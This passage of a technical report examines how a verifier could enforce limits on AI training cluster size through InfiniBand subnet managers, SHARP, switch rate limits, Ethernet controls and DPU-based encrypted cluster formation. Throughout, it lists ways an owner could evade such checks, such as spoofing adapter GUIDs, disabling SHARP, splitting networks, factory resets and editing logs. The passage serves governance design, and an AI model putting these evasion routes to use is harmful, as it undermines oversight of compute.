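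The engineers then discovered that a tenant with administrator rights could change an adapter's GUID. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* calls such spoofing "nearly impossible", but Oracle's experience contradicts this. NVIDIA's security guide also warns that an untrusted adapter could report a false GUID. If two adapters report the same GUID, the subnet manager may disable both, so an attacker could disconnect another customer by copying its adapter's GUID. A list of permitted managers has the same weakness, since it also relies on GUIDs.

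To prevent this, Oracle records the GUID of every adapter and switch while it tests each rack at the factory. It combines these records with the planned network layout to produce a static topology file. If the subnet manager finds the wrong GUID on a switch port, it disables only that port and leaves the genuine adapter alone.

Oracle also gives every device its own management key and changes the keys daily. It turns on the SMP firewall before handing a server to a tenant and locks the setting with a private key, so the tenant cannot turn the firewall off. Tenants can still send other types of management packet, so Oracle limits how many the subnet manager accepts from each server.

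Oracle's design is the closest existing model for a governance system, because it enforces a complete list of permitted ports even against people who control the servers. But Oracle runs the subnet manager, maintains the inventory and holds the private key, so the design offers no protection against Oracle.

### Adding a signed list, a cap and a log

A verifier could adapt this design by signing the list of permitted ports. Each entry could follow the format of NVIDIA's topology file and add the number of accelerators behind the port. The list would also need a version number and an expiry date to prevent the owner from reusing an older, more permissive list.

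The subnet manager would need changes at several steps of the admission sequence. OpenSM already rereads its configuration files at each heavy sweep, and it could check the verifier's signature then. After discovery, it would leave any unlisted port in the Initialize state. Before writing partition keys, it would count the members of each partition and reject any change that exceeded the cap.

The subnet manager would also need a better log. OpenSM records new ports, but an administrator can limit the size of the log file or have OpenSM erase it at start-up. UFM reports when someone last changed the partitions, but it loses this information when it restarts. A governance log would record every request, the GUIDs involved, the version of the list and the outcome. Each entry could include a hash of the previous one to make deletions detectable, and the manager could send the verifier a copy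 of each entry as it was written.

Changing the subnet manager alone would not be enough, because a switch accepts new tables from any sender with the right M_Key. An owner with the keys could run an ordinary copy of OpenSM and skip the new checks. The switch firmware would have to hold the verifier's public key and refuse to activate a port, or change its partitions, without a signed permit. It would also have to keep the optional partition check always on.

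A leaf switch cannot count a partition's members on other switches, but it can check permits for its own ports. If a trusted device signed no more than 1,024 permits for a partition, the switches could enforce the cap together. That device would have to cancel a port's old permit before issuing a new one to another port, or the owner could collect more than 1,024 valid permits over time.

### A request for 1,100 ports

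Suppose the limit is 1,024 ports per partition and the owner wants 1,100 for one training job. In UFM today, the owner would submit a P_Key and a list of 1,100 GUIDs, and UFM would return a code for success or for a bad request. NVIDIA's documentation for this interface, *PKey GUIDs Rest API*, gives no maximum number of members, so the request would presumably succeed.

NVIDIA also offers an automated workflow that looks up the partition, finds the GUIDs, adds them, confirms that they are present and records the result. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand PKey Member Add* states that none of this requires approval. According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand PKey Member Update*, a related workflow requires approval only when a change removes members. That rule protects running jobs from accidental disconnection, but a verifier would need approval for additions and not for removals.

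A modified manager would check the request before adding anything. It would discard duplicate GUIDs, confirm that the rest were on the signed list, count them together with any existing members, and compare the total with the cap. Here the total is 76 over the cap, so the manager would reject the whole request and log it. It could admit the first 1,024 ports instead, but the training job would then start with 76 ports missing and probably fail.

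The rejected ports would remain Active as limited members of the default partition. They could exchange packets with the manager but not with each other.

The owner might try again with two requests, one for 600 ports and one for 500. The first would succeed, but the second would fail if the manager checked the partition's resulting size and not just the number of ports in the new request.

Next, the owner might create two partitions, one with 600 ports and the other with 501, and put one port in both. Neither partition exceeds 1,024 ports, but together they contain 1,100 different ports that can exchange data through the shared one, so the manager would have to count overlapping partitions as a single group. Under this rule, the two Los Alamos partitions would form one group of twelve servers. Clusters that share storage in this way would need an exception, perhaps with a strict limit on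 the storage servers' data rate.

### Replaced cards, failover and separate networks

Even without an attack, a verifier who relies on a list of ports can miscount accelerators, because a GUID does not show what is behind the adapter port. If each rack of 72 accelerators connected to the fabric through only four ports, 1,024 ports would serve 256 racks, or 18,432 accelerators. To establish the count, the verifier would have to inspect the racks or obtain evidence from the accelerators. Checking against the topology file would also fail to reveal a different adapter that uses the same GUID on the same switch port.

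When a broken adapter is replaced, the new card has a new GUID, so the subnet manager blocks it until someone updates the list. Oracle automates this update, but if an outside verifier had to sign it, the server could sit idle for hours. The verifier could instead approve spare adapters in advance and count only the adapters in use toward the cap. NVIDIA's topology file lists one device for each switch port, so its format would have to change to allow any of several devices.

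Training can continue if the subnet manager fails, because the adapters and switches store their own partition tables and can keep enforcing them. However, no new port can become Active until a manager returns. When a standby OpenSM takes over, it rewrites the partition and forwarding tables on all the switches, so a standby with an old list, or without the cap, could accidentally undo the rule.

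All the managers need the same signed list and log. Oracle's *Sun Datacenter InfiniBand Switch 36 HTML Document Collection for Firmware Version 2.1* describes a precedent, an older switch whose master manager automatically copied its secret M_Keys to the standbys. If an administrator added a switch with a different key, someone had to correct the mismatch by hand.

Separate networks in one building are harder to handle. The InfiniBand Trade Association's *InfiniBand Architecture Specification* says that one subnet can support tens of thousands of nodes and that routers can join several subnets. Each subnet has its own master, and SMPs never leave their subnet (Harnedy and Swortwood, 2002, *Definitions of Managed Objects for the InfiniBand Subnet Management Agent (SMA)*). According to Debian's *OPENSM(8)* manual page, OpenSM configures only the network attached to its chosen port, even if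 the server is connected to others.

An owner could use this to multiply the cap. For example, an owner might have 1,024 servers, each with eight accelerators and eight network ports. The owner could connect the first port of every server to one network, the second to another, and so on, with no links between the eight networks. Each network's subnet manager would find exactly 1,024 ports and approve them. But NVLink connects the accelerators inside each server, so all 8,192 could train one model together.

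To prevent this, the verifier would have to combine the lists from every network and match ports that belong to the same server. UFM can already merge member lists from several installations for one P_Key, but an owner could use a different P_Key on each network. The signed list should therefore record the server as well as the port.

### Subnet managers inside NVLink systems

NVIDIA's newer NVLink systems also use a subnet manager. Their switches share part of their design with NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, and the NVLink Subnet Manager is a modified version of the InfiniBand subnet manager. NVIDIA (2019) describes the arrangement in the manual for its Fabric Manager software, since updated for these systems. The subnet manager writes the switches' routing tables, while Fabric Manager handles routing on the accelerators and manages partitions. Servers with eight H100 accelerators have an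 older generation of NVLink switch, which Fabric Manager configures without a subnet manager.

In servers with eight B200 or B300 accelerators, both programs run on the server. In GB200 racks, which NVIDIA says hold up to 72 accelerators, the subnet manager is part of the NMX-Controller, an application that runs on the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* defines an NVLink partition as a group of accelerators inside a hardware isolation boundary. The default partition lets all the accelerators in the system communicate, and an administrator can create smaller ones.

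NVLink partitions give a verifier a possible control point for traffic that never reaches the cluster network. Because they consist of accelerators rather than adapter ports, the verifier could also use them to help determine how many accelerators are behind each InfiniBand port. The same approach could work in a cluster that uses Ethernet, because NVLink is separate from the network between racks.

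But an NVLink subnet manager covers only its own server or rack, so it could not enforce a limit of 1,024 by itself. The verifier would have to combine that manager's records with those from every other rack and from the InfiniBand managers. An owner who had agreed to divide a rack into smaller partitions could presumably also remove them with a factory reset. According to NVIDIA's manual for the switches, this returns the controller to its default state, whereas after a reboot the controller restarts automatically and keeps its configuration.

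## Enforcing in the switches: in-network reduction, port limits and Ethernet

A subnet manager plays no part in the data traffic once it has admitted a port. The switches forward every packet, so a verifier could use them to measure or slow a job while it runs. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches can also do some of the arithmetic of training, but only for jobs that register with a central program. A verifier might try to enforce a cap on job size by having that program refuse larger jobs.

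### Adding gradients inside the switches

SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), NVIDIA's system for adding up gradients inside the switches, depends on a program called the aggregation manager, which normally runs on the same server as the master subnet manager.

According to NVIDIA's SHARP manual (2024), a job begins when one of its processes, rank 0, sends a request to the aggregation manager. The manager chooses a tree, a set of switches and links that connects the job's members, and tries to leave enough links free for later jobs. It then configures the switches in the tree and sends instructions back to rank 0. When the job ends, the manager deletes the tree.

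Suppose a job has 64 accelerators, with 32 on each of two leaf switches. In each all-reduce, every accelerator sends its gradient once, to its leaf switch. The leaf switch adds the 32 gradients number by number and sends a single partial sum to a spine switch. The spine switch adds the two partial sums and sends the total back to the leaf switches, and each leaf switch sends one copy to each of its 32 accelerators.

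NVIDIA says SHARP's key, the AM_Key, ensures that only authorised switches add up the data. The key does not limit which servers may start a job or how many may join one.

The manual describes a reservation mode, which NVIDIA designed for clouds with several tenants. In this mode, a server cannot use SHARP until an administrator reserves it through UFM. The administrator can tie each reservation to a partition key and limit the number of jobs or trees. None of these limits caps the number of accelerators in a job, so a verifier would need to add a check on the size of each reservation.

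### Counting a job's members

To build a tree, the aggregation manager must identify the adapters in the job. Its records could therefore show a verifier each job's size, members, and start and end times. Partition tables are less informative because they list the ports that may communicate, whether or not they are working together.

However, a job appears in these records only if it uses SHARP. NCCL, the NVIDIA library that most training software uses for operations such as the all-reduce, has a setting that disables the SHARP plugin and makes NCCL use its own methods instead. Anyone who can start a training job can change that setting, and the job will then run without contacting the aggregation manager.

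Even a job that uses SHARP may look smaller than it is. If an owner splits each copy of a model across 64 accelerators, each accelerator holds a different portion of the gradient and has to combine it only with the matching accelerator in every other copy. With 16 copies, 1,024 accelerators are training one model, but each all-reduce has only 16 members. The records could show 64 small jobs, and the verifier would have to work out that they belonged together. If several accelerators shared an adapter, some of them would be hidden from the switch records, just as they would be from a subnet manager.

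The records also do not separate training from inference, since accelerators that share one copy of a model may perform all-reduces during both.

Finally, the owner controls the records. The aggregation manager's log has five levels of detail, and an administrator can change the level without restarting the program. The program also saves files that it reads back after a restart, and the manual includes a warning not to modify them. The program deletes each tree when the job ends, so an inspector who examined the switches a day later would find no trace of the job there. The verifier would need a copy of each record at the time the program wrote it.

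The records would still be a useful check on a cooperative owner's declarations. According to the manual, changing a partition does not automatically update the SHARP reservation, so an administrator has to change both. A mismatch between them could help a verifier find mistakes.

### Training without SHARP

Refusing to build a tree would not stop a training run, because the accelerators can add up the gradients themselves. In a ring all-reduce with N accelerators, each divides its gradient into N pieces. For N − 1 rounds, every accelerator passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each accelerator then holds the finished sum for one piece. The finished pieces go around the ring for another N − 1 rounds until every accelerator has all of them.

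Each accelerator sends 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N of the gradient, for a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the gradient's size. With SHARP, it sends the gradient once.

Take 1,024 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit link (50 GB/s), and a gradient of 16 GB, which corresponds to eight billion parameters at two bytes each:

- Ring: 2 × 1,023/1,024 × 16 GB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 0.64 seconds
- SHARP: 16 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.32 seconds

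The ratio approaches two as the number of accelerators grows but stays below it, so losing SHARP cuts all-reduce bandwidth by at most about half. If a training step takes ten seconds, the extra 0.32 seconds would lengthen it by about 3%, or less if the accelerators keep computing during the exchange. By comparison, the proposed cap of 1 MB/s would slow even one of these links by a factor of 50,000.

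The calculation ignores the delay in each round. At five microseconds per round, 2,046 rounds would add only about 10 milliseconds, but delays matter more for small messages, where SHARP can help by more than a factor of two. In a 128-server test in the manual, an 8 KB all-reduce took 38 microseconds, while a 16 KB one took only 15. SHARP's mode for large messages starts at 16 KB by default, and the 8 KB message was probably too big for the low-latency mode and fell back to ordinary methods. Gradients usually travel in much larger blocks, so the factor of two is a better guide for training.

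NVIDIA's own comparison roughly agrees with the calculation. NCCL performs better on a 400-gigabit InfiniBand network with SHARP than on an 800-gigabit network without it, according to *Networking for the Era of AI* (2025). An owner denied SHARP could therefore recover most of the lost performance by buying faster links.

Large-scale training does not need SHARP on the cluster network. NVIDIA developed SHARP for InfiniBand, but Reflection's 6,144-accelerator run used Ethernet. Cisco (2025) tested its Ethernet switches with 64 H100 accelerators. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B took 5.2 minutes on average, which matched or beat some published results from InfiniBand clusters. This test used LoRA, which exchanges little data, so it is weaker evidence about full pretraining than Reflection's run.

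A verifier could still offer SHARP as a reward for registering jobs. An honest owner might accept the extra paperwork for a faster all-reduce, but an owner trying to hide a run could easily do without the speedup.

### Counters, rate limits and access lists

Switches have other tools that apply to all traffic, whether or not a job uses SHARP. Port counters are the simplest. Cisco's management software, Nexus Dashboard, records how much traffic is sent and received on each link, as well as signs of congestion, such as how often a device signalled its neighbour to pause. A verifier checking an interconnect limit would mainly need the byte totals.

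A rate limit restricts traffic as well as measuring it. An administrator can set a port to a lower speed, but the available speeds are far too high. Even a 10-gigabit port carries 1.25 GB/s, over a thousand times the proposed cap. The switch would instead need a traffic limiter that drops or delays packets above a chosen rate.

The network's layout determines where that limiter can go. Cisco built a 256-accelerator network with eight leaf switches and four spine switches. Each leaf switch has 32 links to servers and 32 to the spine switches, so 256 links connect the two layers. Cisco then joined two such units into a 512-accelerator cluster with 16 leaf switches and eight spine switches.

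If each unit of 256 is a pod, a limit on the links from its leaf switches to the spine would slow traffic between differently numbered ports in the same pod, which the rule allows at full speed. Dividing 1 MB/s among 256 links would also leave each with only about 4 KB/s.

A better arrangement would give each pod its own four spine switches and join the pods through a single metered link. The two pods would need 24 switches, the same number as in Cisco's 512-accelerator cluster. The leaf switches already occupy every spine port, so the owner would have to give up one leaf-to-spine link in each pod to free a port for the metered link. The verifier would monitor one port per pod, but would also have to check that no other cable left the pod.

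RDMA performs poorly when packets are lost, so Cisco's switches use priority flow control, which makes a sender pause before a buffer overflows. If the metered link out of the pod is slow, it could trigger pauses that spread backwards and delay permitted traffic inside the pod. Sending outside traffic through a separate queue without flow control would avoid this. Ordinary internet protocols can resend lost packets, which is good enough for prompts and answers.

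In NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet system, the switch measures congestion and the SuperNIC in the server slows the traffic down. This works well for performance, but a verifier relying on the switch alone would need a limit that holds even if the SuperNIC does not act on the switch's measurements.

Access lists are rules for which packets a switch forwards or drops, usually based on their addresses. They could prevent two pods from communicating directly, much as partition keys do on InfiniBand. But a server allowed to reach both pods could relay data between them, and an access list does not limit how much data the server relays. An owner could also assign a permitted address to a different server. Access lists are therefore more useful for closing unwanted routes around a metered link than for replacing the link.

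### A switch chip that copies traffic

Counters do not capture the content of traffic, which a verifier may need in order to check what a pod is doing. A passive splitter on optical fibre can divert part of the light to a recording device. Copper cables, which connect many accelerators within a rack, are much harder to tap because the signal is too degraded to copy without special electronics.

One solution is to copy the data inside the switch, where it is already in digital form. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calls such a switch a "tapswitch". The chip's designer would add a connection that sends a sample of the traffic to a monitoring device. Cankaya estimates that the connection would take up little chip space and would not delay the original traffic.

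The altered chip would be especially useful in NVLink switches, where it could capture traffic that stays within a rack. A tap on the links between racks captures only the traffic that leaves a rack.

The monitoring device would not have to give the verifier the owner's data. In the wider system that Cankaya describes, taps record the time, packet headers and a hash of the content, and sign the result. The owner keeps the content, and the verifier can later ask for a particular item and check it against the hash.

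Sampling works well for detecting ordinary training because the exchanges are large. A 16 GB gradient fills about four million packets of 4 KB each, so recording one packet in 100,000 would catch about 40 of them. But at that rate a verifier would usually miss a single 100 MB exchange, which has only about 25,000 packets. To catch compressed or infrequent exchanges, the verifier would have to record a larger share of packets.

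Only the switch vendor can make this change, because the chip is proprietary. Cankaya also considers tapping retimers, the small chips that restore a signal partway along a cable, but their makers would have to add an interface too. Current retimers each delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds. Cankaya expects either method to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

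For NVLink, a regulator would need NVIDIA's cooperation. Ethernet switch chips have more suppliers, but still few enough for a regulator to approach individually. *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (Morgan, 2026) names Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco. NVIDIA also makes these chips, and it had the highest revenue from data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches* (Liang, 2026). Even if the suppliers cooperated, the change would apply only to new chips, so existing clusters would need new switches.

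### Enforcing rules on Ethernet

By default, an Ethernet switch can start forwarding traffic on a new port as soon as the link comes up, without waiting for a subnet manager. The owner can require 802.1X authentication, as Oracle did on its older clusters, so that each server must first prove its identity to an authentication service.

That proof can use a certificate and a private key, so it can be much harder to fake than the GUID an InfiniBand adapter reports. But the owner normally runs the authentication service and can turn the requirement off for any port. The verifier would need to control the service and keep the switches from bypassing it.

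A verifier could also try to exclude unauthorised servers by blocking the routes to them, but this is less reliable. In Cisco's 256-accelerator cluster, the switches exchange routes through eBGP, a protocol in which each switch sends its neighbours the addresses it can reach. A leaf switch does not need eBGP to forward traffic between two of its own ports.

In Cisco's design, this loophole could cover the entire cluster because each leaf switch connects to one port on every server. Even with no routes between the leaf switches, all 256 accelerators could train a model together by also using NVLink, as they could across eight separate InfiniBand networks. Cisco reports that its own jobs already fit within one unit and keep most of their traffic off the spine.

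Virtual networks are closer to InfiniBand partitions. Cisco's 512-accelerator cluster uses VXLAN, which wraps each packet in an extra header that identifies its virtual network, so switches can keep groups of servers apart even when they share the same physical links. The header adds 50 bytes per packet but has almost no effect on speed. In an all-reduce test with 64 accelerators, Cisco measured 390 GB/s with ordinary routing and 389 GB/s with VXLAN. These figures use a standard benchmark measure, not the speed of a single link. However, whoever configures the switches can move a server from one virtual network to another.

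Many owners configure their switches through a fabric controller, a central program such as Nexus Dashboard. It can apply the same settings to every switch and display a map of the network, so it is a convenient source of evidence when the owner cooperates. But Ethernet switches keep running without it, and an administrator can usually log in to a switch and change its settings directly. NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches also have a separate management connection, so a verifier would have to guard direct access to the switches on either type of network.

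The largest owners can also replace the switch's operating system. Morgan writes that hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres) and cloud builders separate the operating system from the switch hardware. They often buy "white-box" switches, which come from contract manufacturers and can run software from another supplier or the owner. IEEE ComSoc's *Ethernet gains on InfiniBand in data center connectivity market* (2026) describes white-box makers as the top choice of AI hyperscalers.

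An owner who writes the operating system can also change how it reports counters or applies rate limits. To prevent this, the hardware would have to refuse any operating system the verifier had not approved. That would take away some of the flexibility that attracts these buyers to white-box switches.

### How many clusters have a subnet manager

InfiniBand used to dominate AI clusters, with over 80% of the market in late 2023, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). Dell'Oro is a market research firm that tracks sales of switches for the networks between accelerators.

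By 2025, Ethernet had more than two-thirds of those sales. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI among its adopters. Ethernet's share was still about two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026, even though InfiniBand sales more than tripled. Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) attributes much of InfiniBand's growth to upgrades of existing clusters, which suggests that many InfiniBand owners are staying with it. Ethernet extended its lead in the second quarter, according to Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks*.

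These are shares of new sales, and the installed base includes older equipment. If total sales doubled every year from 2023 to 2026, while InfiniBand's share fell from 80% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and a third in 2025 and 2026, InfiniBand would account for about 40% of everything sold over the four years. The 2024 share is the midpoint of the 2023 and 2025 shares, and the calculation is based on dollars rather than accelerators, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

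NVIDIA's management has given a figure more favourable to InfiniBand. In results for the quarter ending in October 2025, it said customers attach its accelerators to Ethernet at roughly the same rate as to InfiniBand, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. If that comparison covers only NVIDIA's own network products, it leaves out accelerators connected through other companies' Ethernet switches.

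A rule based on InfiniBand subnet managers would therefore reach between a third and a half of the installed base and about a third of new equipment. It would miss many of the largest new clusters, which a cap on training would most need to cover.

The subnet managers inside NVLink systems could fill part of this gap, but Ethernet is starting to compete with NVLink too. Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026) reports that "scale-up" Ethernet, which connects accelerators over the short distances that NVLink covers, has entered volume production. Clusters that use it instead of NVLink would have no NVLink subnet manager for a verifier to rely on.

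## Enforcing at each server's network adapter

Every server in a cluster needs an adapter, whether the network is InfiniBand or Ethernet. A check in the adapter therefore works without a subnet manager, which most new clusters lack. In most servers today, however, the gradients do not pass through the DPU, which is the obvious device to run the check.

### How a DPU is separated from its server

A DPU is in effect a small computer on a network card. According to its June 2026 datasheet, NVIDIA's BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores, up to 128 GB of memory and up to 512 GB of storage, and handles up to 800 gigabits per second. It also has its own baseboard management controller (BMC), a chip for remote administration, and a 1-gigabit port for a separate management network. An administrator can use that port to install software on the DPU without going through the server.

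NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) is a guide to deploying BlueField-3 DPUs in zero-trust mode. In this mode, the DPU appears to the host (the server's main system) as an ordinary network card, and the host cannot access the DPU's management functions. The server's data traffic passes through a routing program on the DPU, and even a tenant with full administrator rights on the server cannot change that program's rules. An administrator can instead run the same hardware in NIC mode, as an ordinary card, so a verifier would have to check the DPU's mode as well as its model.

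The guide also explains how to install DOCA Argus, which reads parts of the server's memory from the DPU. Argus can list and hash the programs running on the server without any software installed there. Cloud providers use it to find intruders. A verifier could use it to check which training software a server is running, although many owners would object to giving an outsider that much access.

Secure boot, one of two features that protect the DPU's own software, makes the device check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it. *Part II* of a series on hardware for verifying AI rules (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a physical attack on this step. The attacker disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, and an unprotected chip may then accept unsigned firmware.

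Attestation lets an outsider check what the device is running. The BlueField-4 supports SPDM, a standard attestation protocol. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the device returns a message containing that number and hashes of its firmware, both signed with a private key. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. But a genuine DPU with approved firmware could still have the wrong settings, such as a limit of 400 gigabits per second where the rule allows 100 kilobytes per second. The signed message would also have to include the limit and the list of permitted peers.

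These measures protect whoever administers the DPU. In its guide, NVIDIA tells administrators to set the same BMC root password on every DPU that its management software controls. Someone with that password could presumably reconfigure all of those DPUs.

### Amazon's Nitro cards

Cloud providers already rely on adapters for security. In Amazon's Nitro system, a separate card takes over security-sensitive operations from the server and forms the boundary that isolates customers' virtual machines, according to Petrie and Aarne. Other cloud companies do something similar but publish less about it. Amazon also replaces the usual adapters in its NVL72 systems with its own, which shows that a company can put its own device between NVIDIA's accelerators and the network without redesigning the accelerators.

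Nitro enforces a boundary against tenants, but Amazon designs and runs the cards. A verifier would therefore need Amazon to accept a card that Amazon could not reprogram. Petrie and Aarne think the largest cloud companies could replace their custom network hardware with a version built for verification, but that this would be costly.

### Which adapter carries the gradients

Most AI servers have separate adapters for the front-end and back-end networks, and the DPU usually serves the front end.

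NVIDIA's DGX H100 and H200 servers have eight ConnectX-7 chips for the accelerators. Separate slots hold the BlueField-3 and other cards for storage and general networking, according to NVIDIA's *Linking DGXs, Switches, ConnectX-7 & ConnectX-8 Adapters, and BlueField-3 DPUs Overview*. Newer rack systems, in which each server is a compute tray, keep this separation. NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* lists one BlueField-3 per GB300 tray for management and storage, and a separate board with ConnectX-8 adapters for traffic between accelerators. The DGX GB200 uses InfiniBand to connect accelerators in different racks and Ethernet for storage, management and outside traffic. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* describes the same division, with the Salina DPU at the front end and the Vulcano adapter between accelerators.

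A rule that only required a BlueField-3 in every server might not put the device on the path that gradients take. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes clusters in which a BlueField-3 SuperNIC carries each accelerator's traffic, but in another cluster a BlueField-3 could handle only storage.

Limiting the SuperNICs alone would not be enough either. The DPU in a GB300 tray can carry about 480 gigabits per second, or 60 GB/s, across its two ports. A rack has eighteen trays, so its DPUs could together send 1.08 terabytes per second. At that speed, sending the 1.342-terabyte gradient of DeepSeek-R1 would take about 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds over the SuperNICs of a cluster like Reflection's. An owner could still train comfortably over the storage network, so a verifier has to limit the DPUs as well.

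For racks that only run inference, a simpler option may be to leave the SuperNICs unplugged. NVIDIA notes in its description of these topologies that inference does not necessarily need the network between accelerators, and an NVL72 rack can hold a large model by itself. With the SuperNICs unplugged, the DPUs would be the main route out of the rack, and an inspector could check the empty sockets by eye. However, the owner could plug the cables back in between visits. This arrangement also rules out services that split one model across racks, and it would inconvenience an owner who moves racks between training and inference.

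### BlueField Astra

NVIDIA announced a more flexible solution, BlueField Astra, in January 2026 for its Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. In earlier designs, software on the host configures the SuperNICs, so a tenant who rents the whole server may be able to change their settings. Astra takes that job away from the host and gives it to the DPU. NVIDIA describes a dedicated connection between the BlueField-4 and each ConnectX-9 SuperNIC in the tray. An operator would set a traffic limit as follows:

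1. The operator's management software sends the limit to the DPU through its management port.
2. A program on the DPU's processors converts the limit into SuperNIC settings.
3. The DPU writes those settings to each SuperNIC over the dedicated connection, bypassing the host.
4. The SuperNIC applies them to the traffic in hardware.

The gradients go straight from the accelerator to the SuperNIC and out to the network. Bypassing the DPU is important for performance, because a single 800-gigabit-per-second DPU could not carry the combined traffic of several fast SuperNICs. The tenant can use the SuperNICs to move data but cannot inspect or alter how the DPU has configured them.

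According to NVIDIA, the DPU now controls all network traffic into and out of the server for the first time. A verifier could cover both the gradient path and the storage path with one program on one device per tray. But an attacker who takes over the DPU can open every port in the tray.

Astra does not cover traffic over NVLink. It is also new and, according to the BlueField-4 datasheet, available only on "select" Rubin platforms, which leaves out the H100, GB200 and GB300 clusters already in service. On those clusters, a verifier would have to replace the adapters, or unplug the SuperNICs and meter the DPU.

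NVIDIA adds that keeping the settings on the DPU gives cloud providers clearer audit trails, but those records help a verifier only if the provider cannot edit them.

### The flexHEG case for adapters

Petrie and Aarne make the most developed argument for using adapters. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), adds a guarantee processor to an accelerator to run the checks, and a secure enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the accelerator. They consider putting the guarantee processor in the accelerator chip, its memory, the adapter or the server's control module, and call adapters "a strong candidate".

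Their main reason for using the adapter is that it sits on the data path. If accelerators in different servers can exchange data only through the device that runs the check, an owner cannot feed that device false readings without disrupting the training job. The server's control module would be easier to replace, but the accelerators' data does not pass through it, so an owner could more easily falsify what it measures. A check on the adapter also doesn't depend on how the accelerator works inside, which would help a verifier adapt one design to several makes of accelerator.

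This holds only for data that leaves the server. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's connection towards the cluster network at 128 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s over NVLink and about 3,000 GB/s to its own memory. Because the network connection has less bandwidth, encrypting its traffic takes less computation. They estimate that encrypting all of it would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the accelerator's computing power, compared with 3% for NVLink. But the lower bandwidth also means that most of the data an accelerator handles never reaches the adapter. An adapter can use direct memory access to read the accelerator's memory, which would fill part of the gap, but a verifier would then have access to the owner's model as well as its traffic.

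Their other security argument is that an adapter is simpler than a server's main processor and so has fewer weaknesses to attack. This is convincing for a plain network card or a SuperNIC, but much less so for a BlueField-4, which has a 64-core NVIDIA Grace server processor and runs containerised programs for networking, storage and security. The computing power that lets a DPU run a complicated check also makes it harder to secure. Petrie and Aarne suggest one solution, which is to use only a small part of a component for the check. A verifier could then focus on auditing a short program that holds the peer list, sets the limit and signs the reports.

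The strongest practical argument for using adapters is that owners could fit them in existing servers much sooner than accelerators with built-in checks could displace older ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build checks into all leading accelerator designs, and that the older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Displacing the older chips would therefore take about four to eight years in total. However, an owner could also remove the adapter. It would need regular upgrades too, because an adapter that cannot keep up with the network would slow permitted work.

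Enforcement at the adapter is limited because each adapter measures only its own traffic. Each accelerator sends 1.98 times the size of the gradient in a ring all-reduce with 100 accelerators and 1.9998 times in one with 10,000, so nobody could distinguish the two rings from a single adapter's counters.

### Turning local checks into a cluster-wide cap

An adapter does not have to measure the cluster if it refuses to exchange data with anything outside an approved list. Someone else can count the list. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to set this up, which they call encrypted cluster formation:

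1. The owner declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique ID for each.
2. Each adapter works out from this declaration which devices it needs to reach.
3. It asks an outside governance system for permission. If the system approves, it returns a certificate and the recipients' public keys, along with any limits on bandwidth or time.
4. The adapter generates a random session key to encrypt the data it sends.
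5. It encrypts that session key with each recipient's public key and sends the result.
6. Each recipient recovers the session key with its own private key and can check that the sender is approved too.
7. The recipient loads the session key into its encryption hardware and can now read the sender's data.

In another version of step 3, each adapter looks up the public keys in its own table. This removes the dependence on an outside service, but the table does not limit how many devices may join a job. To cap that number, the verifier would need either the approval service or a signed list with a fixed number of members.

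The adapters in a group should all hold the same list, so that they cannot get around the adjustable cap by relaying data around a ring. If the list has 128 members, each member's partners are also on it, so relayed data never reaches a 129th. The verifier must make sure that no adapter can use two lists at once, since an adapter with two could pass data between groups.

Encryption also removes the need to trust the switches, as O'Gara and colleagues pointed out. An owner can ordinarily impersonate an InfiniBand adapter by copying its identifier, but with encryption this would not help, because the impostor would still lack the genuine device's private key.

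If each sender shares one key with all its recipients, a pod of 128 adapters needs 128 session keys, compared with 16,256 if every sender used a different key for every recipient. But an attacker who breaks into one adapter can read everything addressed to it and forge messages from the devices whose keys the adapter holds. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a hash of their recent traffic with their private keys, which would expose the forgeries.

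On InfiniBand clusters that use SHARP, the switches add up gradients, which they cannot do if the gradients are encrypted. Each of these switches would need its own guarantee processor and keys, or the owner would have to do without SHARP. The BlueField-4 already has encryption hardware for IPsec, TLS and PSP, but these protocols run over IP, so they suit RoCE better than InfiniBand. That is an advantage for the Ethernet clusters that a subnet manager cannot reach.

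### A pod of 128 accelerators

Suppose a rule lets a pod of 128 accelerators communicate with each other at full speed but restricts what they exchange with everything else. The owner has 32 servers, each with four accelerators, four SuperNICs and one DPU that controls the SuperNICs. If every accelerator produces 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes each, the pod needs 2.56 MB/s for inference. The verifier allows 3.2 MB/s in each direction, or 100 KB/s per server.

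The verifier signs a list of the 128 SuperNICs and sends it to the 32 DPUs, with a version number and an expiry date. Each DPU then applies these settings:

| Connection | Permitted peers | Limit in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four SuperNICs | The 128 on the signed list | None |
| The DPU's own data ports | The gateway that passes on users' requests | 100 KB/s in total |
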